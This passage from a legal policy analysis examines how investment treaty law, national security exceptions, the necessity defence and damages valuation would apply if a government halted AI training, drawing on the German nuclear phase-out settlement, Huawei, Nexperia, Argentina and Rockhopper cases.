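Parliament passed a compensation law before the deadline, but the law could take effect only once the European Commission had either approved it under state aid rules or issued a binding statement that approval was unnecessary. The Commission's competition department sent only an informal letter, which the environment ministry treated as binding. In its *Order of the First Senate of 29 September 2020* (2020), the Federal Constitutional Court found that the law had therefore never entered into force. The court added that the law would not have solved the problem anyway, because companies had to try to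 sell their quotas first without knowing what terms the state would consider reasonable. Parliament still had to act, more than two years after the deadline.

### The 2021 payments

The court published its order on November 12, 2020, nine days before the second arbitration hearing began. On March 5, 2021, the government announced a settlement with all four companies, and the parties signed the contract on March 25.

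| Company | Brought a treaty claim? | For unused 2002 quotas (million euros) | For lost investments (million euros) | Total (million euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | Yes | 1,425 | 0 | 1,425 |
| RWE | No | 860 | 20 | 880 |
| EnBW | No | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| E.ON | No | 0 | 42.5 | 42.5 |

These figures come from the German environment ministry's *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*. The ministry valued unused quotas at 33.22 euros per megawatt-hour for both Vattenfall and RWE. The government paid Vattenfall that price for 35.3 TWh and made up the difference on another 13 TWh that E.ON bought from Vattenfall at 13.92 euros per megawatt-hour. Including the 181 million euros from E.ON, Vattenfall received 1,606 million euros before tax.

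The Bundesumweltministerium's *Bericht zu TOP 14 für die 109. Sitzung des AfU* (2021), a report to parliament's environment committee, explains that the ministry began its calculation with the after-tax profit the companies could have made by producing the electricity. The ministry used the profit of a typical power producer and then allowed for taxes and interest.

Anti-nuclear campaigners thought the settlement too high. One objection was that the government paid well over twice the 13.92 euros that E.ON, the main buyer, was willing to pay for the same quotas. But E.ON's price is a poor guide to what the quotas were worth, because E.ON knew that Vattenfall had almost nobody else to sell to. Another objection was that a typical producer would have run its plants more reliably than Vattenfall had run Krümmel and Brunsbüttel. However, the court had already decided that the long shutdowns did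 not count against Vattenfall, since the 2002 law had set no deadline for using the quotas. The critics' better argument is that the court required only an adequate payment, so the government could probably have offered somewhat less. It is impossible to tell how much less, because no judge ruled on an amount.

Vattenfall's chief executive, Anna Borg, took the opposite view, calling the deal "a conservative implementation of the court decisions in Germany" in the company's *Understanding to terminate disputes on German nuclear phase out*. Vattenfall had an interest in making the sum look modest, but it did get less than a third of what it had originally sought in arbitration.

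### Whether the treaty made Germany pay

Opponents of investor-state arbitration often cite the case. In a question recorded in the Bundestag's *Vattenfall-Klage gegen die Bundesrepublik Deutschland*, members of the Left party saw Vattenfall's claim as a striking illustration of how such claims affect the decisions of elected governments. According to a 2024 question in the Bundestag, the case ended in a settlement in which Vattenfall received 1.4 billion euros. That is true, but the question does not mention the Constitutional Court, so a reader would naturally conclude that Germany paid because of the treaty.

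The payments follow the court's rulings closely. Germany paid for unused 2002 quotas and for investments made between October 2010 and March 2011, the two things the court had said it must address. RWE, which had brought no treaty claim, got the same price per megawatt-hour as Vattenfall. EnBW received 80 million euros although it had not joined the constitutional complaint. The stated purpose of the contract, which appears in the Bundestag's *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs* (2021), is to comply with the court's decisions.

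Vattenfall also received nothing for the cancelled extension, which probably accounted for much of its arbitration claim. Its experts had valued the plants as of March 14, 2011, when the extension was still law. If fear of the tribunal had driven the settlement, Vattenfall would probably have received something for the extension.

So Germany would have had to give Vattenfall some form of settlement even if the Energy Charter Treaty had never existed. The treaty may still have affected the amount. The court had not set a price, and Germany was negotiating with a company that might win several billion euros from the tribunal. The contract required the companies to end all their proceedings, including the arbitration, and Bundesregierung's *Energy shift* describes this as part of what the government got in return. The arbitration could have influenced the price even though RWE got the same one.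 The government had lost in court partly because it treated competitors unequally, so it could hardly offer Vattenfall a higher price than RWE, and any pressure from the arbitration could have raised the price for both.

Without records of the negotiations, nobody can say how large this effect was. The case also gives little indication of how a tribunal would judge a similar closure, because the arbitrators never decided whether Germany's closure was an indirect expropriation, whether the police powers defence applied, or whether Germany had treated Vattenfall fairly.

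### What a training halt would have in common with the phase-out

A German training halt could easily resemble the events of 2011. Many governments are now encouraging companies to build data centres, but an AI accident abroad might suddenly change their minds. Under the court's reasoning, Germany could respond even if the accident revealed nothing new about the models developers were training in Germany. It could also act alone. The court rejected the argument that closing German reactors was pointless while reactors across the border kept running, and a developer would no doubt make much the same argument about training in America and China.

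This reasoning would matter most to an American developer with a data centre near Frankfurt, because the United States has no investment treaty with Germany. The developer's German subsidiary could bring a constitutional complaint, as the power companies did. A company owned by a Gulf state might be unable to bring one, since the exception for Vattenfall rested on EU law, so it would have more reason to look for a treaty.

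Unlike the power companies, AI developers could argue that the government had welcomed their data centres as ordinary industry and never mentioned a risk of catastrophe. The court gave parliament unusually wide latitude because the dangers of nuclear power had long been known and the law had recognised them since 1959. Rules that already treat the largest models as a special risk would weaken the developers' argument. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

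Under the court's approach, government encouragement to invest, even a promise in a coalition agreement, would create no protected expectation, but a law might. If parliament voted to guarantee data centres access to power for AI training and then halted training a few months later, owners could claim the money they had spent in between. In the nuclear case this came to only 142.5 million euros for all the companies, but AI companies can spend that much on a single order of chips. A government seriously considering a halt should therefore say so before passing new incentives, or at least include a warning in them.

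About 94 percent of the German compensation was for unused production quotas, which the companies held by law in exchange for a right they had given up. These quotas have no obvious counterpart in AI, because no AI developer has a statutory right to a fixed amount of training. A developer that had only bought chips, hoping to use them for years, would be closer to the power companies' position on the cancelled extension, for which they received nothing. Its case would be somewhat stronger than theirs, because it had paid for the chips itself.

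But a government could create the same problem by phasing in a halt. Suppose it gave each developer a final allowance of computing power to ease the transition, and the developers dropped their lawsuits in return. If a trigger finding a year later led the government to cancel the allowances, it would be in Germany's position in 2011. To avoid this, the law should state from the start that the allowances end without compensation if there is such a finding, and officials should not describe them as payment for anything. Developers might then be less willing to drop their lawsuits.

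The government would also need to check how its deadlines affected competitors. If it let companies finish training runs that had already begun, a developer that had started in May would get its new model, while a rival that had planned to start in June would get nothing from a cluster of the same size. The distinction may be justified, for example because stopping a run halfway wastes the money already spent on it. Germany had no comparable justification for closing Krümmel early, and it ended up paying compensation for the unequal treatment.

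## National security and emergency defences

A state accused of breaching an investment treaty can argue that it was protecting the country. Some treaties contain a security exception, a clause that leaves each state free to protect its essential security interests. Under almost any treaty, a state can also plead necessity, a rule of customary international law that excuses a breach in an extreme emergency. Both defences can answer claims of unfair treatment as well as expropriation, whereas police powers generally answer only expropriation claims. A state covered by a security exception has not breached the treaty and normally owes nothing, while a state excused by necessity may still have to pay compensation.

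Only a minority of bilateral treaties contain a security exception, though many American ones do, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Turning up the Heat on Tech Investors*. Under treaties without one, a government may have only the defence of necessity, whose conditions are much harder to meet.

### Who judges what security requires

Some exceptions let the state decide for itself whether a measure is necessary. The American model treaties of 2004 and 2012 cover any measure that a state "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. A tribunal can then review little more than whether the state is acting in good faith. The International Court of Justice took that approach in Djibouti v. France (2008), which concerned a similar clause in a treaty on criminal investigations. A state that exempted its own laboratory from a halt would have trouble showing good faith.

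KORUS goes further, providing in a footnote that if a state invokes the exception in an investor's case, the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies". The American developer with a data centre near Seoul could therefore meet every condition for bringing a claim and still lose once South Korea invoked the exception. The United States would have the same protection against a claim by a Korean fund. South Korea might still hesitate to invoke the exception, because it would have to declare that a measure against an ally's company was a matter of national security.

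Other clauses cover only measures that *are* necessary, and tribunals decide for themselves whether a measure qualifies. Lightfoot and colleagues observe that tribunals have generally read such exceptions narrowly. A government could easily show that a model able to help someone build a biological weapon threatened its security. The fear that humans could lose control of a model is a newer kind of security concern, but protecting the population's lives is no less essential than addressing the financial crisis that one tribunal accepted in Argentina's case.

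### One satellite contract, two results

In 2005 Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency, agreed to lease satellite capacity to Devas, an Indian company with foreign shareholders. The satellites would use radio spectrum that India's armed forces also wanted. In February 2011 a cabinet committee decided to annul the contract, citing the needs of the military and of civilian users such as the railways. Devas's Mauritian shareholders brought a claim under India's treaty with Mauritius, and Deutsche Telekom, another shareholder, brought one under the treaty with Germany.

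India's treaty with Mauritius protects any action "directed to" essential security. In 2016 a majority of the tribunal held that India did not have to prove that annulling the contract was necessary, and gave India's judgment considerable deference. But the military was only one of the intended users of the spectrum, so the majority attributed 60 percent of it to security needs and treated the loss of the other 40 percent as expropriation. India later had to pay compensation only for that 40 percent, about $111 million plus interest.

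The German treaty allows restrictions only "to the extent necessary" for essential security. In 2017 the second tribunal was not satisfied that the annulment was mainly meant to protect security or that India needed it for that purpose, so it rejected the security defence and found that India had breached the fair and equitable treatment standard. The later award was for about $93 million plus interest. White & Case cites the two cases as an example of tribunals reaching different conclusions, but much of the difference comes from the wording of the two treaties.

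India lost part of this defence because its motives were mixed, although Ontario's mixed motives did not make its wind moratorium unlawful. A cabinet paper on a training halt might mention the danger of the models, the strain on the electricity grid and the chance for local companies to catch up. Under the first tribunal's approach, the exception would cover only the danger of the models. Spectrum can be divided by megahertz, but a tribunal dividing a training halt would have to estimate how much of the decision was about safety, and the claimant would quote every mention of electricity as evidence of other motives.

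Canada won a national security case without relying on a treaty exception. Global Telecom, an Egyptian company, had financed a new Canadian mobile operator, mostly through non-voting shares because Canadian law limited foreign control. When Canada relaxed the limit, the company tried to convert its non-voting shares into voting shares. The government reviewed the plan on national security grounds and would not let the company take control. The tribunal dismissed the claim in 2020, and White & Case describe its deference to the security decision as significant. A government defending a halt under a treaty without a security exception could ask for similar deference. However, Global Telecom was only refused greater control of a business, whereas a halt could make an existing data centre useless.

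### Huawei's claim and Hikvision's threat

Huawei's case against Sweden should show how far that deference extends to a ban on foreign technology. In October 2020 the Swedish telecoms regulator allowed four operators to bid for 5G frequencies on condition that they install no new Huawei or ZTE products in their networks' central functions and remove existing ones from those functions by January 1, 2025. A Swedish court upheld the decision in 2021.

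Huawei's *Request for Arbitration* (2022) alleges unfair treatment, discrimination and expropriation. Huawei had more than 300 research engineers and consultants in Sweden and sold equipment to all the major operators. It says that customers cancelled orders and that the 25-year licences shut it out of the Swedish 5G market while competitors take its place. Its main competitor, Ericsson, is Swedish. Tech Observer's *Chinese IT major Huawei drags Sweden to court over 5G ban* (2022) reports an initial claim of 5.2 billion kronor, then worth about 550 million dollars.

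Sweden asked the tribunal to hear its objections separately, but the tribunal refused because the objections were intertwined with the merits, according to Law360's *ICSID Denies Sweden's Request To Bifurcate Huawei's 5G Ban Claim* (2023). The hearing took place in London in late 2024, and ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024) set June 20, 2025 as the deadline for final submissions. A year later, International Arbitration Database's *Huawei v Sweden* still listed no award.

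The 1982 treaty between China and Sweden has no security exception, so Sweden must persuade the tribunal that the ban was fair, or plead necessity. Gabrielle Kaufmann-Kohler, who presides over the tribunal, also presided in Deutsche Telekom's case, but there she applied a security exception. Sweden acted on what Huawei's equipment might make possible, and Huawei calls those concerns unsubstantiated. A ruling on how much evidence a state needs for such a forecast would be directly relevant to AI. But Sweden named two Chinese suppliers, so it also faces a discrimination claim, which a general computing threshold for AI would largely avoid.

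Hikvision, the Chinese camera maker, faces a different problem, a carve-out in Canada's treaty with China. A carve-out is a clause that removes a class of measures or claims from a treaty's protection or from arbitration. This one covers Canada's decisions, after a national security review, on whether to permit an investment. Canada ordered Hikvision to close its Canadian business in June 2025, citing Chinese laws that oblige companies to assist state security bodies. Hikvision challenged the order in Canada's Federal Court but had only threatened a treaty claim when White & Case wrote in 2026. In a treaty claim, Hikvision could argue that closing an established business is different from refusing to permit one, but it would have to win that argument before a tribunal could consider whether the order was fair.

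### Security measures that led to payment

On June 24, 2026, a Danish court ordered the state to compensate TDC NET, Denmark's largest digital-infrastructure operator, for a security measure directed at Huawei equipment. TDC NET had built part of its fibre network with Huawei products since 2011, and the country's cybersecurity agency ordered it to remove them in 2023. The company sought 195 million kroner and won 80 million, about US$12 million (Xu, 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear*).

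The court applied the Danish constitution, so the judgment does not bind investment tribunals, but its reasoning would still interest data centre owners. The court found that the order went beyond ordinary regulation because TDC NET had built the network in good faith, the ban in practice forced the company to replace all of it, and the order applied to TDC NET alone. The company was therefore entitled to full compensation, even though the state had acted for security reasons. An order for one named operator to dismantle its AI cluster would be similar, whereas a general halt would not single anyone out.

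Britain paid 100 million pounds to the Chinese power group CGN when it excluded the company from the Sizewell C nuclear project in 2022, although no judgment required it to. Wolters Kluwer suggests the payment may have avoided an unlawful expropriation.

### Nexperia and the emergency that had not happened

The Netherlands may have to rely on the defence of necessity. On September 30, 2025, its economics minister used a 1952 emergency law to take power over major decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. The government feared that Wingtech would move production and technology to China. It suspended the order in November, after China restricted exports of Nexperia's chips and then agreed to ease the restrictions.

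Wingtech gave notice of a treaty dispute in October 2025, starting a six-month negotiation period. In May 2026 it was preparing to file a claim and put the damage to itself and its investors at more than 8 billion dollars, according to Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference*. It is unclear whether Wingtech has filed since. Onno Hennis, a lawyer quoted in the article, doubts that it would recover the full sum, partly because an Amsterdam court took control away from Wingtech's management within days of the minister's order and may have caused more of the loss than the order did. The court's role only partly helps the Netherlands, because a state is also responsible under international law for what its courts do.

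The dispute over control continues in both countries. Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* reports that in November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw a lawsuit it had brought in China or face penalties of up to 300 million euros. Wingtech plans to appeal.

The treaty between China and the Netherlands has no security exception, so Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold* considers whether the Dutch order could qualify as necessity. It identifies two difficulties. First, the ministry said it wanted to keep chips from becoming unavailable "in an emergency", which suggests that no emergency existed yet. Second, although China's export restrictions later showed how badly a shortage could hurt European carmakers, China imposed them in response to the order. The Netherlands would be citing a crisis that its own order had helped to provoke, and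 that could happen whether or not the order was in force. A government that halted AI training as a precaution, before any accident, would also face the first difficulty.

### The conditions for necessity

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the conditions for a necessity defence in Article 25 of its articles on state responsibility. A dispute over a system of dams on the Danube shows how strictly courts apply them. Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build the dams, but Hungary suspended its part of the work in 1989 and later abandoned it, fearing for Budapest's drinking water and the river's ecology. The International Court of Justice ruled on the case in 1997.

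The state must first have an essential interest at stake. Hungary met this condition because the court accepted that a country's natural environment can be an essential interest.

A grave and imminent peril must threaten that interest. The court held that a peril can be imminent even if the harm is far off, but only if it is already certain and inevitable. Hungary's evidence was too uncertain.

The state's act must be the only way to protect the interest. Under the Commission's commentary, the state must use any other lawful measure that would work, even if it is more expensive or less convenient. Hungary could have protected its water by other means, including treatment.

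The act must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the state to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community. An investor's financial loss would rarely amount to such an impairment.

Even a state that meets all these conditions cannot plead necessity if the treaty rules the defence out or if the state itself contributed to the situation. The commentary requires that contribution to be substantial. The court held that Hungary had helped to bring about the situation it complained of.

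### Argentina's crisis before two tribunals

Argentina privatised its gas industry in the 1990s and promised investors tariffs calculated in dollars and adjusted for American inflation. During the economic collapse of 2001 and 2002, it stopped the adjustments and converted the tariffs into pesos, which soon lost most of their value. CMS and LG&E, two American companies with shares in Argentine gas businesses, each brought a claim under the treaty between Argentina and the United States. Argentina relied on the treaty's exception for measures "necessary" to protect public order or essential security, and on the separate defence of necessity under customary international law.

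| | CMS (2005) | LG&E (2006) |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the crisis? | Severe, but short of total collapse | Serious enough to threaten the state's essential interests |
| Were the measures the only way? | No, Argentina had other options | Yes, it needed a broad recovery package |
| Had Argentina contributed? | Yes, substantially, through its own policies | The investor had not proved it |
| Result | No excuse; damages of 133.2 million dollars | Excused from December 1, 2001 to April 26, 2003; damages of 57.4 million dollars for losses outside that period |

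Both tribunals were unanimous, and one arbitrator, Francisco Rezek, sat on both. The LG&E tribunal relied mainly on the treaty's exception and used necessity to support its conclusion. The CMS tribunal treated the two defences as almost the same test, which an annulment committee criticised in 2007 as a manifest error of law. Security exceptions, for instance, usually contain no condition about whether the state contributed to the danger, so a state that fails the necessity test may still satisfy the exception. But the committee could not annul the award for such an error, so it left the damages in place.

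The tribunals also disagreed about whether a state that successfully pleads necessity must compensate for the loss it caused, which Article 27 of the Commission's articles leaves open. The CMS tribunal thought that it must, because the investor should not bear the cost of rescuing everyone else. The LG&E tribunal made the investor bear its own losses during the emergency. The annulment committee's reasoning could reconcile the two positions, because there is no breach to compensate if a treaty exception applies, whereas a successful necessity plea leaves open whether the state must pay.

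Either way, the excuse lasts only as long as the emergency. Argentina's lasted less than seventeen months, until the country, in the tribunal's view, had a stable government again. An AI halt could last far longer, and the government would have to show that the emergency continued throughout.

### A catastrophe that experts only forecast

Hardly anyone who warns of an AI catastrophe calls it certain and inevitable, so a halt based only on such a warning would probably fail the test that Hungary failed. The Commission's commentary is more helpful to governments because it accepts some uncertainty about the future if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. A trigger finding based on tests of an existing model would be much stronger evidence than a prediction about models two generations away.

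The government could also argue that imminence should depend on when it loses the chance to act. Once a dangerous model exists, its weights could be stolen, and no later order could retrieve every copy. The last chance to prevent the harm may therefore come before training begins, perhaps years before anyone is hurt. This seems the best answer to the problem of timing, but the court in the Danube case also required proof that the harm would otherwise occur.

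It would be at least as difficult to show that a halt was the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Lightfoot and colleagues think this condition will defeat most attempts to justify technology regulation as necessity, because less restrictive alternatives usually exist. The government would need evidence that licensing, inspections and better-guarded data centres would all fail. Germany's constitutional court accepted the nuclear phase-out even though reactors across the border kept running. But a national halt could hardly meet the "only way" condition if developers elsewhere could still cause a catastrophe. An international halt that covered all the leading developers would be far less open to that objection.

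An owner could accept that the halt was necessary and still demand compensation. Investment treaties allow expropriation if the state compensates the owner, so the breach would be the refusal to pay, and refusing to pay the owner of an idle computing cluster does not make anyone safer. Argentina could argue that it was running out of money, but a rich country would find it harder to argue that leaving investors uncompensated was the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

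Earlier support for AI could also count against the state. Many governments have courted data centres with tax breaks, fast permits and cheap power. Under the CMS tribunal's approach, years of such policies might amount to a substantial contribution to the danger, especially if officials had ignored warnings or blocked safety rules. The LG&E tribunal placed the burden of proof on the investor and gave Argentina credit for trying to limit the crisis, so a government that had funded safety research and regulated the largest models would have a stronger case under its approach. Merely permitting a lawful industry should not count as a substantial contribution, or hardly any state could plead necessity. The contribution rule would most affect countries where companies developed the most dangerous models with government support. A small state that hosted one foreign cluster could more fairly argue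 that others had created the danger.

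## How much a tribunal would award and whether it could be collected

If a government's defences against a claim over a training halt failed, the tribunal would have to value the owner's loss. Two tribunals have done this for unbuilt offshore energy projects. One awarded an oil company two thirds of what it claimed, though a committee later annulled the award, and the other awarded a wind developer less than 5 percent of its claim. An investor that wins may also wait years to be paid, as holders of awards against Spain have.

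### Full reparation and fair market value

The basic rule comes from a 1928 judgment about a factory at Chorzów that Poland had taken from its German owners. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state must undo, as far as it can, all the effects of its unlawful act. Tribunals therefore compare the investor's actual position with the one it would have been in if the state had kept its promise.

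For an expropriation, tribunals usually award the investment's fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller if both were well informed and neither had to trade. Treaties typically set the valuation date just before the expropriation, or before the public knew of it, so that a fall in price caused by the state's own announcement does not reduce the award.

That rule could lead to disputes under a halt agreement. Once governments had signed one, buyers would pay less for a data centre because a trigger finding might idle it. The state would argue that the lower price was the true market value, and the owner would reply that the state's own plan had depressed it. The state would have the better argument against anyone who bought after the signing, since that buyer presumably paid the lower price.

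Treaties rarely say how to calculate compensation for unfair treatment, so tribunals ask what loss the breach caused. Suppose a tribunal accepted a training halt as lawful but faulted the government for two years of indecision afterwards. The halt would have happened even without the breach, so the developer should recover only what the indecision cost it, such as rent on a site it would otherwise have given up. Tribunals do not always limit compensation this strictly. In Windstream's first case, the arbitrators accepted Ontario's moratorium and faulted the government only for leaving the project in limbo afterwards, yet they began their calculation with the value of the whole project.

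### Future income or money spent

The discounted cash flow method values a business by the income it is expected to produce. A valuer forecasts each year's income after costs, weighting good and bad outcomes by their likelihood. The valuer then reduces the later years' figures, because a dollar in five years is worth less than a dollar today and might never arrive. Germany's environment ministry started from a similar estimate of future profit when it priced the unused nuclear quotas.

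The main alternative is to repay what the investor spent. The investor can prove this amount with invoices, and the tribunal doesn't have to forecast the project's earnings. But the method ignores any profit the investment would have made, and it can overpay an investor whose project would have failed anyway.

Tribunals often refuse to award lost profits to a business that has never operated, because it has no record from which to project them. Metalclad's landfill in Mexico never opened, so the tribunal based its award of about $16.7 million on what the company had spent. Bear Creek sought more than $500 million for its Peruvian silver project but received $18 million, also based on what it had spent.

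The rule has exceptions. In Tethyan v. Pakistan (2019), the tribunal forecast the cash flows of a copper and gold mine before construction had begun. It awarded more than $4 billion before interest, although the investors had spent about $220 million. Tethyan had a detailed feasibility study, and copper has a world price. An AI developer could offer no comparable evidence for a model it had not yet trained.

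### Two unbuilt projects

Rockhopper, a British oil company, wanted to drill in the Ombrina Mare field off Italy's Adriatic coast. Italy banned drilling within 12 miles of the shore in 2010 but exempted pending applications in 2012. The environment ministry approved Rockhopper's project in August 2015. That December, after protests and a call by ten regional councils for a referendum, Italy removed the exemption. In 2022 a tribunal held that the ministry's approval had given Rockhopper a right to a production concession, and that refusing the concession was a direct expropriation.

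Italy invoked the precautionary principle, which allows a government to act before the science is certain. The tribunal replied that Italy had already investigated the environmental risks and cleared the project, so it could not keep invoking precaution on new grounds. A government that certified a training run as safe and then stopped it would face the same objection and would at least need new evidence.

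According to IISD's *ICSID tribunal finds that Italy committed an unlawful expropriation*, Rockhopper used a cash flow model to put its loss at 275 million euros. Italy argued for 13 million because the field had never produced income. Its main reference point was the roughly 36 million Rockhopper had paid in 2014 for the business that held the permit. The tribunal chose 184 million, a figure from a forecast Rockhopper had made before that purchase. It trusted the forecast because Rockhopper had wanted to buy cheaply, so it had no reason to exaggerate.

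The award is hard to reconcile with a market price. Little more than a year before the refusal, Rockhopper had bought a business that included the field, and the tribunal awarded it five times what it had paid. The tribunal explained that the ministry's approval had turned a speculative asset into a legal right. That could justify some increase, but the tribunal relied on a forecast made before the approval.

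Italy also complained that neither side had proposed this valuation and that it therefore had no chance to test the assumptions. On June 2, 2025, a committee annulled the award for another reason, without ruling on that complaint. ICSID's *Decision on Annulment* (2025) explains that the arbitrator Rockhopper appointed had not disclosed that Italian courts convicted him in the 1990s over his work as a lawyer. Italy's highest court later annulled the convictions because the time limit for prosecution had passed, but the committee still found reasonable grounds to doubt his independence in a case against Italy.

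Italy remained exposed after the annulment. IISD's *Rockhopper Launches New ICSID Arbitration After Award Annulment* (2026) reports that Rockhopper started a new ICSID case and collected 31 million euros from annulment insurance it had bought in October 2024. But the company missed out on 65 million euros from a deal to turn its award into cash, and it may have to repay part of the insurance money if it recovers anything from Italy, according to AJ Bell's *Rockhopper Exploration swings to loss after 2025 arbitration blow*. Meg Kinnear, a former secretary-general of ICSID, heads the new tribunal, according to IISD's *New Tribunal Constituted for Rockhopper v. Italy Resubmission*.

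Windstream also asked the tribunal to value its offshore wind project by discounted cash flows, as part of its claim for 568 million Canadian dollars. It had a power contract and a grid connection but lacked a secure right to the site and some of its permits. An expert for Canada testified that the industry does not usually value offshore wind farms by their cash flows until financing is in place. The tribunal agreed and used a third method, the prices buyers had paid for comparable projects.

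The tribunal based its 2016 award on the sale prices of seven early-stage wind projects, which ranged from 0.01 to about 0.1 million euros per megawatt. It chose 0.07 million, which made Windstream's 300 megawatts worth 21 million euros, or 31.2 million Canadian dollars. It subtracted the 6 million dollar security deposit, which Windstream still had, and awarded the remaining 25.2 million. As a check, it compared the valuation with Windstream's spending, which it estimated at 8 to 10 million dollars. The valuation was higher, but developers usually sell a project for more than they have spent on it.

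The same expert said that an operating wind farm could sell for up to 4.5 million euros per megawatt, more than sixty times the figure the tribunal used. A project's stage of development can therefore matter more than its size. A company with a working data centre and signed customers would be in a much stronger position than Rockhopper or Windstream. A company with only a plot of land and an order for chips would be closer to Windstream, and a tribunal could value its project from recent sales of similar sites.

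### What three kinds of order would cost

Every input in the following example is assumed. A foreign company owns a data centre that would earn 2.0 billion dollars a year, after running costs, for eight years. The discount rate is 12 percent. Running existing models for customers brings in 60 percent of the income, and training brings in the rest. The data centre's value is the sum of the discounted yearly incomes:

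Value = C/(1 + r) + C/(1 + r)² + … + C/(1 + r)ⁿ = C × [1 − 1/(1 + r)ⁿ] ÷ r

C is the yearly income, r the discount rate and n the number of years. With the assumed figures, the value is 2.0 × [1 − 1/1.12⁸] ÷ 0.12, or about 9.94 billion dollars.

A training halt would remove 0.8 billion dollars a year and leave 1.2 billion. If the halt lasted for the first two years, the loss would be 0.8/1.12 + 0.8/1.12², or about 1.35 billion. The longer formula gives the other two losses.

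| Order | Income lost per year (assumed) | Duration (assumed) | Loss today | Share of total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year training halt | $0.8 billion | 2 years | $1.35 billion | 14% |
| Permanent training halt | $0.8 billion | 8 years | $3.97 billion | 40% |
| Total shutdown | $2.0 billion | 8 years | $9.94 billion | 100% |

Only the total shutdown would clearly amount to substantial deprivation. An owner who lost 14 or even 40 percent would probably lose an expropriation claim and would have to prove unfair treatment or discrimination instead. A government that let companies keep serving customers would therefore reduce both the possible award and the chance of having to pay one.

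The results depend heavily on the inputs. At a discount rate of 20 percent, the data centre would be worth 7.67 billion dollars instead of 9.94 billion, and the two sides' experts would disagree about the rate. Interest can offset much of the reduction a state wins by disputing the inputs. The Rockhopper tribunal set interest at four percentage points above a European bank rate, compounded yearly from 2016. Even at an assumed 5 percent, a loss of 3.97 billion dollars would grow to 5.33 billion over a six-year case.

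### Why AI losses are hard to prove

An investor has to prove its loss as well as the breach. The mining company Eco Oro persuaded a tribunal that Colombia had treated it unfairly but received nothing, because it had not proved what the breach cost it.

The weakest assumption in the example is probably that income stays level for eight years. Newer chips do more work for the same electricity, so older ones earn less each year. In 2025 Amazon cut the period over which it writes off some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. An owner could keep its income up by buying new chips, but the valuer would then have to subtract their cost.

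If the data centre's income instead fell by a quarter every year, the whole site would be worth 5.19 billion dollars, barely half as much as before. A two-year halt would cost 1.19 billion dollars, a smaller sum than before but a larger share of the site's value (23 percent instead of 14). Fast-ageing chips therefore reduce what a state would owe for a permanent halt, but they support an owner's complaint that even a short pause took the best years of its investment.

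The owner's own documents may settle how long the chips would have lasted. Quinn Emanuel observes that financial models for AI infrastructure often assume stable rules for ten to twenty years, and that some lenders accept the chips as collateral. Those lenders need an estimate of how quickly the chips will lose value. An owner that had told its bank the chips would last four years would struggle to persuade a tribunal that they would last eight. Forecasts made before the dispute would also carry more weight than an expert report written for it, as Rockhopper's early valuation did.

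Income from models that do not exist yet is more speculative. A new model may disappoint, or a rival may release a better one a month later. Suppose a developer expected a 30 percent chance of earning $3 billion from its next model and a 70 percent chance of earning nothing. Its expected income would be $900 million, but no past sales could confirm the 30 percent. A company that rents its cluster to others under long contracts could prove its lost income more easily, because the contracts state the price and the term. The cluster's owner might therefore recover its lost income, while the developer that had hoped to train there might recover little more than it had spent.

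An international halt would also stop competitors, so existing models might bring in, say, 75 percent of the data centre's former income instead of 60, which would reduce the loss from a permanent halt to 2.48 billion dollars. The owner might argue that the international halt made its loss larger, because if this one government had kept its treaty promises, the data centre would have gone on training while every rival was stopped, and would have earned a great deal. The government could answer that this could never have happened, because the other states stopped only on condition that everyone did. That answer would not help a government that had acted alone. Foreign rivals would then keep improving, and the owner could lose customers for its existing models too.

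No tribunal has decided whether damages should include the profits an owner lost because a state stopped AI training as too dangerous. The owner would argue that the training was lawful until the order, and that a state which failed to defend the order by citing the danger should not be able to cite it again to reduce the damages. That is fair if the tribunal found the danger unproven. But a state can also lose because it exempted its own laboratory or refused a company a hearing, even though the danger was real. In that case, the state would still have stopped the training if it had treated everyone equally and followed proper procedure, so the damages should not include the lost profits.

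American property law partly supports that view. In the Lucas case, the Supreme Court accepted that a state need not pay for forbidding a use of land that nuisance law had never allowed. Fair market value is a less reliable guide, because buyers pay for the profit they expect, and most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on other people.

### Turning an award into money

All members of the ICSID Convention must enforce the payment ordered in an ICSID award as if it were a final judgment of their own courts. The creditor presents a certified copy of the award, and the court checks only that the copy is authentic. This duty covers only money, so if a tribunal took the unusual step of ordering a government to lift a training halt, foreign courts would not have to enforce that order. Courts can refuse to enforce awards made outside the ICSID system on more grounds, such as the lack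 of a valid arbitration agreement.

States have claimed immunity to try to stop creditors from registering arbitration awards in foreign courts. The UK Supreme Court rejected that argument on March 4, 2026, in cases against Spain and Zimbabwe. A&O Shearman's *No shield for sovereigns* explains that, in the court's view, a state that joins the ICSID Convention submits to other members' courts for the registration of awards. Ashurst notes that courts in the United States and Australia had taken the same position.

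After registering an award, the creditor must still find state property to seize, and the ICSID Convention leaves in place each country's law on immunity from seizure. That law generally protects embassies, military equipment and central bank reserves. Commercial property is easier to seize, but much of it belongs to state-owned companies, and the creditor may have to show that such a company is not really separate from the state.

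Most creditors do not have to collect through the courts. ICSID's background paper *Compliance with and Enforcement of ICSID Awards* (2024) covers damages awards made up to the end of 2021. Of the 111 cases where ICSID knew the outcome, the losing side had paid or settled in 90 percent, creditors had collected through the courts in 7 percent, and they had failed to collect in 3 percent.

The 90 percent figure excludes 40 of the 151 damages awards on which ICSID had information, because enforcement was still pending, the creditor had not pursued it, or the result was unknown. Awards that were paid or settled make up 66 percent of all 151. ICSID also counted a settlement for less than the full award as a success if the creditor was satisfied. Chernykh, Langford and colleagues (2022), in *Compliance with ISDS Awards*, questioned the common assumption that states generally pay, and pointed to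 newer studies of non-compliance.

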